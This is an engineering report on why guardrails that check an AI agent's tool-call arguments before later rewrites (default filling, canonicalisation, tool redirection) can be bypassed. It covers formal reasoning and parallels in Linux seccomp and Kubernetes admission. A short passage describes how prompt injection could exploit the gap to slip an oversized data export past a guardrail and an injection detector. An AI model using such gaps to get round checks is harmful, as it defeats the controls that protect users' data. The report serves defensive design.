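# Why guardrail checks that run before argument rewrites can be bypassed

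## How an agent's tool call is checked, rewritten and run

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task using tools, such as functions that query a database, send an email, edit a file or run a shell command. The model only produces text. When it needs a tool, it writes a *tool call*, a request for the surrounding program, called the runtime, to run a named function with given arguments. The runtime handles everything after that, and it contains many of the controls engineers use to limit what an agent can do.

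A *guardrail* is code that checks a tool call and allows or refuses it. A *rewrite* is any step that changes a call's arguments before the tool runs, such as filling in a value that the model left out. If the guardrail runs first, it checks only the original arguments, so the tool may run with rewritten arguments that the guardrail would have refused.

### From the model's output to the tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between an application and a model, in this case Claude. The developer states which tools exist and what inputs each one takes, and the model chooses when to call them. It never runs anything itself. Its response contains the tool's name and a JSON object of arguments (JSON is a text format for labelled values). It also contains an identifier, which, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, lets the application match the result to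 the request later. A call to an imaginary tool that copies rows out of a database might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_17",
  "name": "export_rows",
  "input": { "table": "customers", "format": "csv" }
}
```

The application takes the arguments out of `input`, runs the function and sends the output back to the model. An agent repeats this loop until the model responds without a tool call.

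The *raw arguments* are the ones the model wrote, and the *final arguments* are the ones the tool receives. In the simplest agent, they are identical. In a larger system, several pieces of code may process the arguments before the tool receives them, some written by the runtime's developers and some by its users. Users often add theirs through a *hook*, a user-supplied program that the runtime calls at a fixed point, such as just before a tool runs.

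Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for hooks in the coding agent Claude Code, traces one tool call. The model requests a shell command that deletes a build folder. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the name in the hook's settings, then compares the command with a narrower pattern. Both match, so Claude Code starts the user's script and passes it the tool's name and input as JSON. The script searches the command for a forbidden kind of deletion, finds it and prints a decision to deny, with a reason. Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had found nothing, it would have exited without output. That does not count as approval, so the call would have gone on to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules.

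An application can check and rewrite a tool call before it runs only if the application runs the tool itself. Anthropic also offers developers a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's own servers. These tools have usually finished running before the response reaches the application, so the application's guardrails can't stop them.

### What guardrails are for

Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails*, which covers applications built with the Java framework Quarkus, lists five purposes for guardrails: security, data validation, privacy, cost control and reliability. In its first example, a guardrail on a money-transfer tool rejects the call if the `amount` argument is negative. The tool does not run, and the model receives the error message as the tool's result, so it can retry with a corrected amount.

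OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes guardrails, which run automatically, from approvals, which pause the agent until a person or a policy accepts or rejects a sensitive action. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires the servers that offer tools to validate all inputs. It also advises client applications to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data leaving the system). A person's approval, like a guardrail's check, is useful only if the tool receives the same arguments that were reviewed.

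OpenAI also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because in a chain of agents, checks on the user's input run only for the first agent, while a guardrail on a tool runs whenever an agent calls that tool. Putting the check close to the tool also gives other code less opportunity to change the arguments afterwards.

In this report, a guardrail always either allows or refuses a tool call. A function that also changes the call's arguments is both a guardrail and a rewrite. Vendors use the word "guardrail" more loosely. A Quarkus guardrail can return a modified request as well as allow or refuse one, and NVIDIA also uses the term for functions that only clean up the logged copy of a call.

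### Why pipelines rewrite arguments

One reason to rewrite a tool call's arguments is to fill in missing values. A tool's inputs are usually described in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that a piece of JSON may contain, and the description can include a default for an optional field. JSON Schema's *Annotations* points out that validation does not fill in that default, so another step has to do it, either inside the tool or earlier in the pipeline.

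Another reason to rewrite an argument is that the same value can be written in different ways. A relative path, a path that starts with `~` and an absolute path may all lead to the same file, and web addresses vary in similar ways. *Canonicalisation* converts these variants to one standard form. Claude Code expands `~` and relative paths for its file tools before any hook runs, so that nobody can evade a path-matching hook by writing the path differently. This rewrite helps the guardrail because it happens before the check. A Quarkus example similarly converts email addresses to lower case.

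Other rewrites supply or correct what the model could not be expected to get right:

- Claude Code's planning mode ends with a tool call whose input from the model is typically empty. The runtime inserts the text of the plan and the path of the plan file before it passes the call to hooks.
- A shell command's timeout may exceed the permitted maximum. Claude Code lowers it to the maximum and does not reject the call.
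- A service with many customers, or tenants, may add the tenant's identifier, region or limits to each call. NVIDIA's agent toolkit NeMo Relay lets developers register code for a single request or tenant for such purposes, and NVIDIA lists "argument enrichment" among the uses of its request intercepts, the functions that rewrite a real request.

The word "redaction" covers two operations, only one of which is a rewrite in the sense used here. AWS News' *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors* (2025) describes code in an Amazon gateway that removes personal data before a request goes on to another service. This is a rewrite because the service receives the redacted text. In NVIDIA's *Add Middleware*, a sample function replaces an `api_key` with a placeholder in the event log only. This is not a rewrite because the tool still receives the real key.

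Pipelines may also wrap the model's shell command in another command that runs it in a sandbox or records its output. A Claude Code hook can do this by returning a field named `updatedInput`. That field replaces the entire input object, so an engineer whose hook returns only the changed value deletes all the others by mistake.

### Two senses of "conditional"

A *conditional guardrail* is one that runs only for certain tool names or arguments, or whose decision depends on them. These two mechanisms look different in code.

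Some guardrails always run and apply a rule that tests an argument. The bank-transfer check works this way, and so does a sample in NVIDIA's guide that refuses a search with an empty query. Other guardrails start only if a filter allows it. Claude Code's hook settings have two such filters: a `matcher` on the tool's name and an `if` pattern that can also cover arguments. With the deletion hook described above, a harmless test command doesn't match the `if` pattern, so the script never starts, which avoids the overhead of a new process.

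A hook's filter is part of the rule because it affects which tool calls the hook checks. On Windows machines without the Git Bash shell, Claude Code sends shell commands through a PowerShell tool and does not register its Bash tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs there. The `if` pattern is also limited, because Claude Code runs the hook regardless of the pattern when it cannot work out which commands a line of shell code would run. Anthropic calls this filter "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for any hard allow or deny.

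Some of the terms are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's "conditional-execution guardrails" can refuse a call, while its "conditional middleware guardrails" temporarily turn off other registered code, including guardrails, based on conditions such as a timer or a health check. If the code for a conditional middleware guardrail breaks, the guardrail it controls stays on. NVIDIA calls this failing open, and Anthropic uses the same phrase for an `if` filter that runs the hook when the match is uncertain. When a guardrail itself *fails open*, the effect is the opposite, because the call goes through even though the check broke. A guardrail that *fails closed* stops the call.

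### The `export_rows` example

Suppose that the tool `export_rows` has a guardrail that refuses a `row_limit` above 1,000 and lets a missing `row_limit` pass. A later rewrite fills a missing `row_limit` with 5,000. In Python the two functions take a few lines:

```python
def guardrail(args):
    limit = args.get("row_limit")
    if limit is not None and limit > 1000:
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"

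def fill_defaults(args):
    args.setdefault("row_limit", 5000)
    return args
```

The runtime calls `guardrail`, then `fill_defaults`, then the tool. With a large enough table, three calls turn out as follows.

| `row_limit` in the raw arguments | Guardrail | `row_limit` in the final arguments | Rows exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | allows | 800 | 800 |
| 5,000 | refuses | none, as the tool does not run | 0 |
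| missing | allows | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Once the default is filled in, the second and third calls are for the same export, but the guardrail refuses only the second, which specifies its size. The other kind of conditional guardrail, which a filter starts only for calls that contain a `row_limit`, gives the same result because the third call never reaches it.

The same gap occurs in plain data validation. The test data in Go's code for the Model Context Protocol includes a schema whose field `bar` must have at least four characters but has the three-letter default "bad". An empty object passes, because the rule applies only when `bar` is present. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for jsonschema, a Python validation library, explains that if validation also filled in such a default, the data "would pass validation the first time, but fail the second", and `export_rows` lacks that second check.

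Allowing calls without a `row_limit` is reasonable if the tool's own default is, say, 100 rows. The guardrail's input includes no sign that another component will set the value to 5,000. Refusing these calls would close this particular hole, but it would not stop a tenant setting from replacing a stated 800 with 5,000. A rewrite is safe only if it cannot turn a call that satisfies the rule into one that breaks it.

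This can happen without an attacker, because the field is optional and a model can validly omit it. If a user asks for a customer list and the model writes the short call shown at the start, the database returns 5,000 records under a policy meant to cap them at 1,000. The fault can go unnoticed for a long time because a log of the guardrail's decisions shows only an approval.

Someone who can influence the model's arguments can also cause this deliberately. That person may be the user, or someone who hid instructions to the model in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI offers a prompt injection detector that runs before and after each tool call and checks that the call fits what the user wanted. It would probably not flag this call, because an export that the user requested, with one optional field missing, fits the user's wishes well enough.

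### A guardrail that misjudges the right value

A guardrail can also make the wrong decision when it receives exactly what the tool will receive. Anthropic documents a case on Windows, where Claude Code passes hooks a file's absolute path with backslashes. A hook that protects a folder by looking for `/src/`, with forward slashes, never finds a match, so the edit goes ahead. The error is in the hook's comparison rather than in a later change to the path, so the hook itself needs fixing. Anthropic advises converting the separators before comparing.

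A reviewer can tell the two faults apart by rerunning the guardrail on the final arguments. The Windows hook still allows the edit, so its logic needs fixing. The `export_rows` guardrail blocks the call when given a `row_limit` of 5,000, so its logic is sound and the pipeline around it needs fixing.

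## Why an approved call can turn into one the check would refuse

The `export_rows` guardrail gives the right answer for any arguments it receives, so making it more accurate would not stop the pipeline from exporting 5,000 rows despite a 1,000-row limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in insurance workflows and calls it "threshold laundering". In its worked example, an insurer must refer an account to a manager if its losses over the past five years exceed $250,000. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, and the account passes. A second document then adds a valid claim of $75,000, but the check does not run again, and the insurer sends an automatic quote on an account with $285,000 of losses.

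### When a rewrite preserves a rule

Let x be the raw arguments and T(x) the final arguments after the rewrite T. P(x) is true if the guardrail's rule P allows x. A pipeline that checks before rewriting tests P(x) but runs the tool with T(x). It is safe only if every call that satisfies the rule before the rewrite still satisfies it afterwards, that is, if P(x) implies P(T(x)) for every x. A rewrite that meets this condition *preserves* the rule.

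One counterexample is enough to show that a rewrite does not preserve a rule. A call to `export_rows` without a `row_limit` is a counterexample because the check approves the original call (P(x) is true) but would refuse the rewritten one (P(T(x)) is false). MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this kind of error as "early validation" (*CWE-179*).

Preservation prevents wrongful approvals but not needless refusals, in which the guardrail blocks a call that the rewrite would have made compliant. To prevent both, P(x) and P(T(x)) must agree for every input x.

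In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) produces both errors with a single rewrite in a simulation of an agent that orders stock. One control replaces a faulty unit cost with a trusted figure, which changes the size and value of the order, and another caps the order's value. When the cap lies between the order's values at the faulty and trusted costs, checking only the original order gives the wrong result. If the rewrite raises the value, the controls approve an order that ends up above the cap, and if it lowers the value, they stop one that would have ended up below it. The simulation uses constructed cases and no language model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how often the errors occur in production.

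### The exact early test

A guardrail that tests P(T(x)) before the rewrite runs makes neither error. Dijkstra (1975) gave the general form of this test, the *weakest precondition*, in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. For a piece of program S and a desired result R, the weakest precondition, written wp(S, R), is the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish with R true. "Weakest" means that the condition excludes no more starting states than necessary.

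Dijkstra's rule for an assignment `x := E` is substitution. For R to hold after the assignment, R with E in place of every x must hold before it. A deterministic rewrite assigns T(x) to x, so the weakest precondition of P under T is P(T(x)).

In the example, the guardrail's rule is "`row_limit` is missing or at most 1,000". A missing limit is later filled in with the default of 5,000, which is over 1,000, so the exact early test is "`row_limit` is present and at most 1,000". This test differs from the original rule only when the limit is missing.

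Substitution by hand works for a two-line rewrite, but rewrites that process text character by character need a tool. *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, by Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, presents one for sanitizers, the functions that escape or remove dangerous text before a web page displays it. Given a forbidden output, BEK finds the inputs that would lead to it, which are the inputs an exact early test would have to refuse. The researchers ran BEK on seven versions of a common sanitizer, HTMLEncode, with attack strings from a public list. None of the seven could output any of the strings aimed at ordinary page text, but six could output 6.5% of the strings aimed at HTML tag attributes, where programmers sometimes use HTMLEncode even though it is unsuitable.

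### Two rewrites in two orders

Suppose that the `export_rows` pipeline gains a second rewrite, which cuts any `row_limit` above 500 down to 500 and leaves a missing one alone:

```python
def cut_limit(args):
    if args.get("row_limit", 0) > 500:
        args["row_limit"] = 500
    return args
```

The table shows the guardrail's decision for three calls, then the `row_limit` the tool would receive under each arrangement if nothing stopped the call.

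| Raw `row_limit` | Early guardrail | Fill only | Fill, then cut | Cut, then fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | allows | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 200 | allows | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5,000 | refuses | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |

If the pipeline only fills in missing limits, the guardrail's only error is approving the call with no limit. If the pipeline fills and then cuts, no call can exceed 500 rows, so the guardrail approves nothing wrongly, but it needlessly refuses the call for 5,000. If the pipeline cuts and then fills, the guardrail makes both errors. It approves the call with no limit, which is the only one of the three that breaks the rule, and refuses the call for 5,000, which would have been cut to 500.

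Dijkstra's rule for consecutive steps, wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), gives the exact early test for each order by working backwards from the end. Suppose the pipeline cuts and then fills. Just before the filling step, `row_limit` must be present and at most 1,000. Before the cutting step, it only has to be present, because cutting reduces any large value to 500. The exact test is therefore "`row_limit` is present". If the pipeline fills and then cuts, the exact test allows every call. A developer who swaps the two rewrites therefore changes which calls the guardrail should refuse, even without editing the guardrail.

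The owner may still want the guardrail to refuse the call for 5,000 rows. A user who asked for 5,000 records and silently received 500 could mistake them for the full list, while a refusal at least produces an error message. A refusal is also less disruptive if the agent can recover from it. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a runtime that checks agents' actions against formal policies, the model can correct a denied call using the runtime's feedback, or the runtime can repair the call with a proof. Retrying is risky in `export_rows`, though, because a model told that 5,000 is too high might drop the optional field, and the guardrail would then approve the call.

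### Rewrites that do not commute

Two rewrites *commute* if they give the same result in either order. Filling and cutting do not commute. Nor did the stock-ordering agent's rewrites after Besanson added a second one, which scales a stock order down until it fits the week's budgets for money and carbon. Besanson ran the two rewrites in both orders on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, costs and budgets, and the results differed for 86 of them. They also differed for 150 of a further 200 combinations off the grid. These proportions depend on which combinations Besanson chose. The results differ because, when the budget step runs first, it fits the stock order to a faulty cost, the other step then corrects the cost, and nothing checks the budget again. Besanson concludes that the order of such rewrites is part of the policy, so engineers should specify it, version it and make it auditable.

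Sanitizers have the same problem. Hooimeijer and colleagues give an example from a Google template framework, where escaping text for HTML and then for JavaScript stops certain attacks that the reverse order lets through. They also compared seven versions of HTMLEncode. Order made no difference in only 12 of 42 comparisons, all of them among four versions that behaved identically. By contrast, of the 136 pairs among Internet Explorer 8's 17 filters, only one pair altered any of the same inputs. Both filters changed those inputs in the same way, so their order didn't matter.

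In *ScriptGard*, Saxena, Molnar and Livshits examined a web application with more than 400,000 lines of code and found two classes of error that came from where developers had placed the sanitizers, although the sanitizers themselves were correct. Reviewing each function separately would miss such faults.

### Sorting rewrites by their effect

The same rewrite can preserve one rule and break another, so a reviewer has to sort rewrites separately for each rule.

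A rewrite preserves the rule if it can only move a value further within the rule's limit. Cutting `row_limit` to 500 is safe under a rule that sets a maximum, and so is removing recipients from a list if the rule limits its length. But lowering a number can break a rule that sets a minimum. If a clean-up tool must keep at least 30 days of backups, a rewrite that caps `keep_days` at 14 breaks the rule.

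*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a policy layer between agents and their tools, and proves that adding a restriction never widens what the layer permits, as long as the other inputs stay fixed. The proof excludes pattern masking, which hides matching text, because masked text is not narrower than the original in any general sense. Redaction therefore does not count as tightening by default. For example, deleting a customer's name from a search filter could make the search match every customer.

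**Rewrites that the rule does not depend on** cause neither error, because P(T(x)) always equals P(x). If the guardrail reads only `row_limit`, changing `format` from `csv` to `json` can't affect its decision. Indirect dependence is easier to miss. In Besanson's simulation, the rewrite changes the unit cost, which the pipeline uses to compute the order value that the cap limits. Besanson suggests drawing a graph of the controls, with an arrow from one to another whenever the first's rewrite can change the second's decision.

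**Rewrites that can widen a value** are the dangerous ones, and they take several forms.

Filling in a missing field is safe if the guardrail would also have accepted the default. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, documents a function that sets `limit` to 10 when a search call has none. That is harmless under a rule that allows up to 1,000 rows. But the function tests for a missing value with `!hookCtx.args.limit`, which in JavaScript is also true when the limit is 0, so it changes a requested limit of 0 to 10. A reviewer who looked only at the default would miss that the function can also replace a value the model supplied.

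A list can grow when the pipeline expands an alias. Suppose an email tool has a rule allowing at most ten recipients, all inside the company. A call addressed to `sales-team` passes the check because it has one recipient with an internal name. If a later step replaces the alias with its 40 members, one of whom is an outside contractor, the final call breaks both parts of the rule. A wildcard in a list of files can cause the same problem.

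Some rules judge several fields together, so a default can be acceptable by itself and still break the rule. Kubernetes' *Limit Ranges* gives an example. Kubernetes runs software in containers across many machines. A container can request an amount of processor time and set a limit on its use, and the request must not exceed the limit. A user requests 0.7 of a processor and sets no limit, so Kubernetes fills in a default limit of 0.5. Both numbers are within the administrator's permitted range of 0.1 to 1, but Kubernetes rejects the result because the request exceeds the limit. A check that ran before Kubernetes added the default would have had a valid request and no limit to compare it with.

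The most complete bypass comes from a rewrite that changes which tool runs. According to NVIDIA's *Function tool_conditional_execution*, NeMo Relay uses the tool's name to choose which guardrails to run, then passes them the raw arguments. If a later step redirects an `export_rows` call to `export_archive`, the guardrails for `export_archive` never run, whether or not the arguments change. Agent software ordinarily supports this kind of redirection. NVIDIA lists routing among the uses of execution intercepts, the NeMo Relay functions that wrap or replace the code that does the work. In the agent framework LangChain, a wrapper function receives the tool call and the tool, and can pass on a modified request. LangChain creates a new request object for this and leaves the original unchanged, so any code that keeps the original still has the unmodified call.

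To include this case in the preservation condition, P has to cover the whole policy by requiring that every guardrail for the tool that actually runs would accept the arguments the tool receives.

### Why the whole chain matters

When there are several rewrites, T is all of them applied in sequence, up to the point where the tool receives its arguments. If each rewrite preserves the rule for every possible input, the whole chain preserves it in any order, even if a different order would produce different arguments. Dijkstra reasoned the same way about loops, where a condition that every pass preserves is still true when the loop ends.

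Rewrites that commute can still turn an approved call into one the check would refuse. For example, two rewrites that each add 300 to `row_limit` commute, but together they raise 600 to 1,200, which breaks the rule. A tester who tries each rewrite only on the raw arguments would miss this, because each one alone raises 600 to 900, which the rule allows.

Kurady and colleagues describe a similar effect in a rule that sends an insurance application to a more senior person if it has at least three exceptions to the guidelines. An application starts with four exceptions. One step merges two of them and another reclassifies one as unimportant, which leaves two. Either step alone would have left three, and the application would still have been escalated. Whichever step runs second takes the total below three, so it makes little sense to blame just one of them.

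A chain can also be safe when one of its rewrites is not. Filling and then cutting preserves the 1,000-row rule because the second step corrects any violation the first introduces. But the early guardrail then depends on `cut_limit`, which the guardrail's author may never have seen. If another developer removes `cut_limit` or moves it before the filling step, calls can bypass the guardrail again.

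Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for a single quantity, but argue that it does not generalise. In a workflow where losses, premiums and exposure reach their final values at different steps, they argue, no single position is late enough to check all of them. That objection is stronger for rules that cover several tool calls, such as a daily spending limit, than for a single call, because all of a single call's arguments are final when the tool's function starts.

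### Rewrites that read a clock, a database or a model's output

So far, T(x) has depended only on x. A rewrite may also read the date to turn "last month" into a range, look up a customer's settings in a database, or use a language model to correct a query. The same raw arguments can then lead to different final arguments, so x alone no longer determines P(T(x)).

When a program has more than one possible outcome, Dijkstra's weakest precondition requires every outcome to satisfy R. Suppose the default `row_limit` comes from a table that contains 500 for some customers and 5,000 for others, and the guardrail has no access to the customer's identity. It can't determine whether a call without a limit will satisfy the rule. An early guardrail must either refuse all such calls, including the harmless ones, or let some bad ones through.

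If the pipeline checks the result of running the rewrite on a copy of the arguments, then runs the rewrite again, the second run may produce different arguments from the ones checked. Between the two runs, someone may edit the settings, the date may change, or the model may give a different answer. The result can vary even when the stored data stay the same. According to the Kubernetes documentation, for example, if a namespace has two sets of defaults, which one applies is not deterministic.

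A language model is the hardest case, because its possible outputs are difficult to list. A reviewer can't show, just by reading the model's prompt, that its rewrite preserves a limit. Ordinary code that runs after the model, such as `cut_limit`, can guarantee a maximum whatever the model writes.

Dijkstra's condition requires the program to finish, but some pipelines may skip a rewrite that crashes and continue with the arguments as they stand. If the fill-then-cut pipeline did this when `cut_limit` crashed, the tool would receive the filled-in 5,000. To rely on an early check in a pipeline that skips crashed rewrites, a reviewer would have to show that the final arguments satisfy the rule for every combination of skipped rewrites.

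The rule may also depend on outside information. *LEANGUARD* gives earlier actions, the state of the backend and prior authorisation as examples. If this information changes after the check, the right decision can change even if no rewrite runs. Besanson's proof of safety explicitly assumes that the relevant state stays fixed between the final check and execution.

### When an early check is enough

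An early check is enough if nothing later rewrites the call and the state that the rule reads does not change. If there are several guardrails and none rewrites anything, their order does not matter either. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, includes proofs in the proof checker Lean that reordering the engine's rules does not change a decision and that adding a local rule cannot undo a denial. Besanson reaches a similar result for controls that only judge an action.

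An early check is still enough when rewrites follow it, provided that every approved call that can reach the rewrites still satisfies the rule after the last one. Calls that something else always stops do not matter. Besanson claimed that checking once was safe only if the rewrites never changed a control's decision, but withdrew the claim after a reviewer found a counterexample in which the decision changed only for actions that another control would have stopped anyway. Similarly, if a separate check refused every `export_rows` call without a `row_limit`, the filling step would have nothing to fill, and the original guardrail would be safe as long as the field stayed required.

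A guardrail can also apply a rule stricter than the exact test. Dijkstra contrasted his weakest preconditions with Tony Hoare's earlier ones, which only had to be sufficient. For the pipeline that cuts and then fills, "`row_limit` is present and at most 1,000" is a sufficient condition. It prevents every wrongful approval and is easy to read, but it needlessly refuses the call for 5,000 rows.

Finally, some rules concern what the model wrote, regardless of what the tool later receives. For example, a service might refuse any call in which the model supplies a `tenant_id`, because only the service's own code should set that field. This guardrail has to run on the raw arguments, because if it ran after the rewrite that adds the correct `tenant_id`, it would refuse every call.

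## How older software settled the order of checks and changes

Engineers knew about this fault long before language models called tools. MITRE's entry on early validation, CWE-179, dates from 2006 and has two narrower entries. CWE-180 covers checks that run before canonicalisation, and CWE-181 covers checks that run before a filter removes unwanted characters. The fix is always to check later, but the programmer then has to know when the last change has happened. Linux, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL all let other people's code alter a request during processing, and each handles this differently.

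### Checking a path before resolving it

MITRE's *CWE-180* gives an example in Java that should return a file path only if the path lies inside an approved folder. The equivalent in Python would be:

```python
def approved_path(path):
    if path.startswith("/safe_dir/"):
        return os.path.realpath(path)
```

In a path, `..` means the parent folder. The input `/safe_dir/../` starts with the approved text and passes the test, but `realpath` then resolves it to `/`, the top of the file system. MITRE's fix is to resolve the path before testing it.

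MITRE's corrected Java still has a small weakness. It resolves the path once for the test and again for the return value, and the answer depends on symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If someone changes a link between the two calls, the code returns a path that it never tested. It is safer to resolve the path once and use the stored result for both purposes:

```python
def approved_path(path):
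    resolved = os.path.realpath(path)
    if resolved.startswith("/safe_dir/"):
        return resolved
```

Even then, someone could change a link after the function returns and before the program opens the file.

### Checking a name before filtering it

The example in MITRE's *CWE-181* is a PHP script that creates a folder for a user. It rejects any folder name that contains `..`, then deletes every `~`, because other scripts use that character to recognise user directories. In Python, the two steps are:

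```python
def folder_name(name):
    if ".." in name:
        return None
    return name.replace("~", "")
```

A name with a `~` between two dots passes the check, but deleting the `~` then puts the dots next to each other. Deleting characters can make a safe name unsafe when the check depends on which characters are adjacent.

Swapping the two steps fixes the script, and so does refusing any name that contains `~`, which removes the rewrite. MITRE's listed mitigation for CWE-181 is to decode and canonicalise inputs before filtering them. That would not be enough here, because nothing in the example is encoded. The broader advice in CWE-179, to check data after both canonicalising and cleaning it, does cover the example.

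MITRE also warns programmers not to decode the same input twice. Web addresses can represent a character as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, so `%3C` stands for `<` and `%25` stands for the percent sign itself. Decoding `%253C` once gives `%3C`, and decoding it again gives `<`. A check for `<` that runs between the two decodings finds nothing. Decoding input before checking it is therefore not enough if a library later decodes the value again.

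By contrast, resolving a path that is already resolved changes nothing, as long as the file system stays the same. Such an operation is called *idempotent*, and Kubernetes requires code that changes requests to be idempotent.

### How often the flaw occurs

MITRE expected early validation errors, in which a program checks its input before cleaning it, to become more common as secure programming spread. This is because the errors usually come from badly implemented defences, and programs that neither check nor clean their input can't have them.

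Public vulnerability records (CVEs) often carry a CWE label for the type of mistake. Radical Notion's *CWE-180* lists 45 CVEs under that label, 39 of them from 2026 and only 3 from 2025. The total is 33 in vuln.today's *CWE-180*, 44 in cve.yack.one's *CWE-180* and 74 in GCVE's *CWE-180*. None of these is an official count from MITRE or the US National Vulnerability Database, and they differ too much to support a precise total or growth rate.

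Changes in labelling may explain part of the apparent rise. CIRCL, which also tracks vulnerabilities, shows a November 2026 record with this label that a database driver's vendor issued for its own product. If more vendors now choose a specific label instead of a general one such as "improper input validation", the count rises even if programmers make no more mistakes. The choice of label clearly affects the totals, since Radical Notion counts only 12 CVEs under CWE-179, although every flaw that fits CWE-180 also fits CWE-179 by definition.

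The records are more useful as evidence of where the flaw occurs. MITRE notes that most reports concern file paths but that the flaw can occur wherever a program validates input. Recent records under CWE-180 also involve web addresses, network addresses and mail server names.

A vulnerability record from October 2026, listed by both GCVE and vuln.today, closely resembles the case of a guardrail that runs only when a filter triggers it. A workflow product chose which validation to run before it had normalised a reference to a workflow step. Someone with a valid token for one paused workflow could use an alternative form of that reference to approve steps that were waiting for other people. The vendor has since fixed the flaw. Running the validation later would not have helped unless the product also chose the validation later.

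### Linux: running the filter again

To open a file or send data, a Linux program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a *system call*, which consists of a number for the operation and up to six arguments. A kernel feature called seccomp lets a program install a small filter that restricts its own system calls and those of any programs it starts. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the filter can read the number and arguments but not change them, and it returns an action for the kernel to take, such as running the call, returning an error or killing the process.

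Another possible action is to consult a *tracer*, a separate process that uses a mechanism called ptrace to observe and control the first one. Debuggers work this way. The steps are:

1. The process makes a system call, and the kernel runs the filter.
2. The filter returns the "trace" action, and the kernel notifies the tracer before running the call.
3. The tracer can leave the call alone, cancel it by changing its number to -1, or turn it into a different call by supplying another valid number.
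4. The kernel continues with whatever the tracer has left.

Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not rerun the seccomp filter after a tracer changed a system call. A tracer could therefore replace a harmless call with one the filter would have refused, and the kernel would run it. The Linux manual warns that on these older kernels a seccomp sandbox must not allow ptrace without extreme care, even if a process may trace only other sandboxed processes.

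The kernel developer Kees Cook fixed this in June 2016. In the commit message, *seccomp*, Cook (2016) gives the same reason and says that the kernel now runs seccomp again after a trace event. A new parameter, `recheck_after_trace`, marks the second run. Without it, a filter that returned "trace" again would send the call back to the tracer, possibly forever. On the second run, the kernel treats "trace" as permission to continue, but a refusal still stops the call.

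Even after the second run, the value checked can differ from the value used because, according to the manual, the kernel often shortens arguments after the seccomp check. On a 64-bit system, for example, the filter receives all 64 bits of an argument, but a system call that takes an ordinary integer ignores the upper half. A filter that blocks one exact 64-bit value may therefore allow another that the kernel shortens to the same integer. To avoid this, the filter's author has to compare only the bits that the call uses.

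The manual recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, partly because a value can often be rewritten without changing its meaning. The same operation may also have two numbers on one machine. A filter that forbids only one of them still allows the operation under the other, while a filter that allows only known numbers refuses all others.

Some arguments are pointers, which give the location of data in memory. When a program opens a file, for instance, the system call contains the address of the file's name, and the program can change the name stored there at any time. According to the kernel's documentation, *seccomp filter*, a filter cannot follow pointers. This protects it from *time-of-check to time-of-use* attacks, in which someone changes a value after a program checks it but before the program uses it. It also means that a seccomp filter can't enforce rules about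 file names.

Linux 5.0 added a way to pass a system call to a supervisor, an ordinary program that can gather more information than a filter can. But Arch Linux's *seccomp unotify*, a copy of the feature's manual page, says the feature is not a way to implement security policy. If a supervisor reads a file name from memory and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the name again, and it may have changed by then.

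### Kubernetes: changes first, checks last

Kubernetes users create and update objects, such as a *pod* (one or more containers that run together), by sending requests to a central API server. After the server has checked the sender's identity and permissions, code called admission controllers can change or reject the request. Administrators can add their own controllers through *webhooks*, services that the API server calls over the network.

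According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server first calls the *mutating* webhooks, which can change the object. Once all changes are complete, the server validates the object itself, then calls the *validating* webhooks, which can only accept or reject it. A rejection at any point ends the request.

The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another, and no single order suits every case. Suppose that one webhook sets a rule for downloading software on every container in a pod, and another then adds a container. The new container lacks the setting because the webhook that would have supplied it has already run. Kubernetes' *KEP-492*, a design proposal, lists running the mutating code again as a way to fix this ordering problem. The API server now reruns its built-in mutating controllers if a webhook changes the object. A webhook's owner can request the same treatment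 with a setting called `reinvocationPolicy`, which has two values:

- `Never`, the default, means that the server calls the webhook at most once for each request.
- `IfNeeded` means that the server may call the webhook again if other code changes the object after its first call.

The word "may" matters because a mutating webhook can also reject requests, so an administrator might put a policy there. If webhook A refuses containers from outside the company and webhook B later adds such a container, A does not check it under `Never`. Under `IfNeeded`, the server can call A again, but if the extra round of calls leads to more changes, Kubernetes does not guarantee A another call. Kubernetes also doesn't guarantee the number of extra calls, and it may reorder the webhooks to keep that number down. A caption in Kubernetes' overview of admission control suggests that any change causes all earlier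 webhooks to run again, which is broader than these rules.

A policy that has to check the final object therefore belongs in the validating phase. Nothing in that phase can change the object, so the API server can call validating webhooks in parallel.

Some of Kubernetes' built-in controllers work in both phases. For example, AlwaysPullImages protects private software on shared machines by making each new pod download its software again, which requires valid credentials. It sets this download requirement in the mutating phase and checks in the validating phase that no later code has changed it. LimitRanger, which fills in the processor defaults described earlier, also splits its work between the phases.

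Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns administrators not to rely on the order in which mutating webhooks run, and says that each webhook and the set as a whole must be idempotent. In one of its examples of bad design, a webhook rejects any pod that already has an `env` label and adds the label to any pod that doesn't. If the webhook runs a second time, it rejects its own output, just as the earlier `tenant_id` check would refuse every call if it ran after the rewrite.

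The same guide recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and then validating the final state. If the service that adds a required setting is down, a request that already contains the setting can go ahead, and one that lacks it fails the later check. This only works if the validating webhook fails closed, which is the default, though an administrator can change it.

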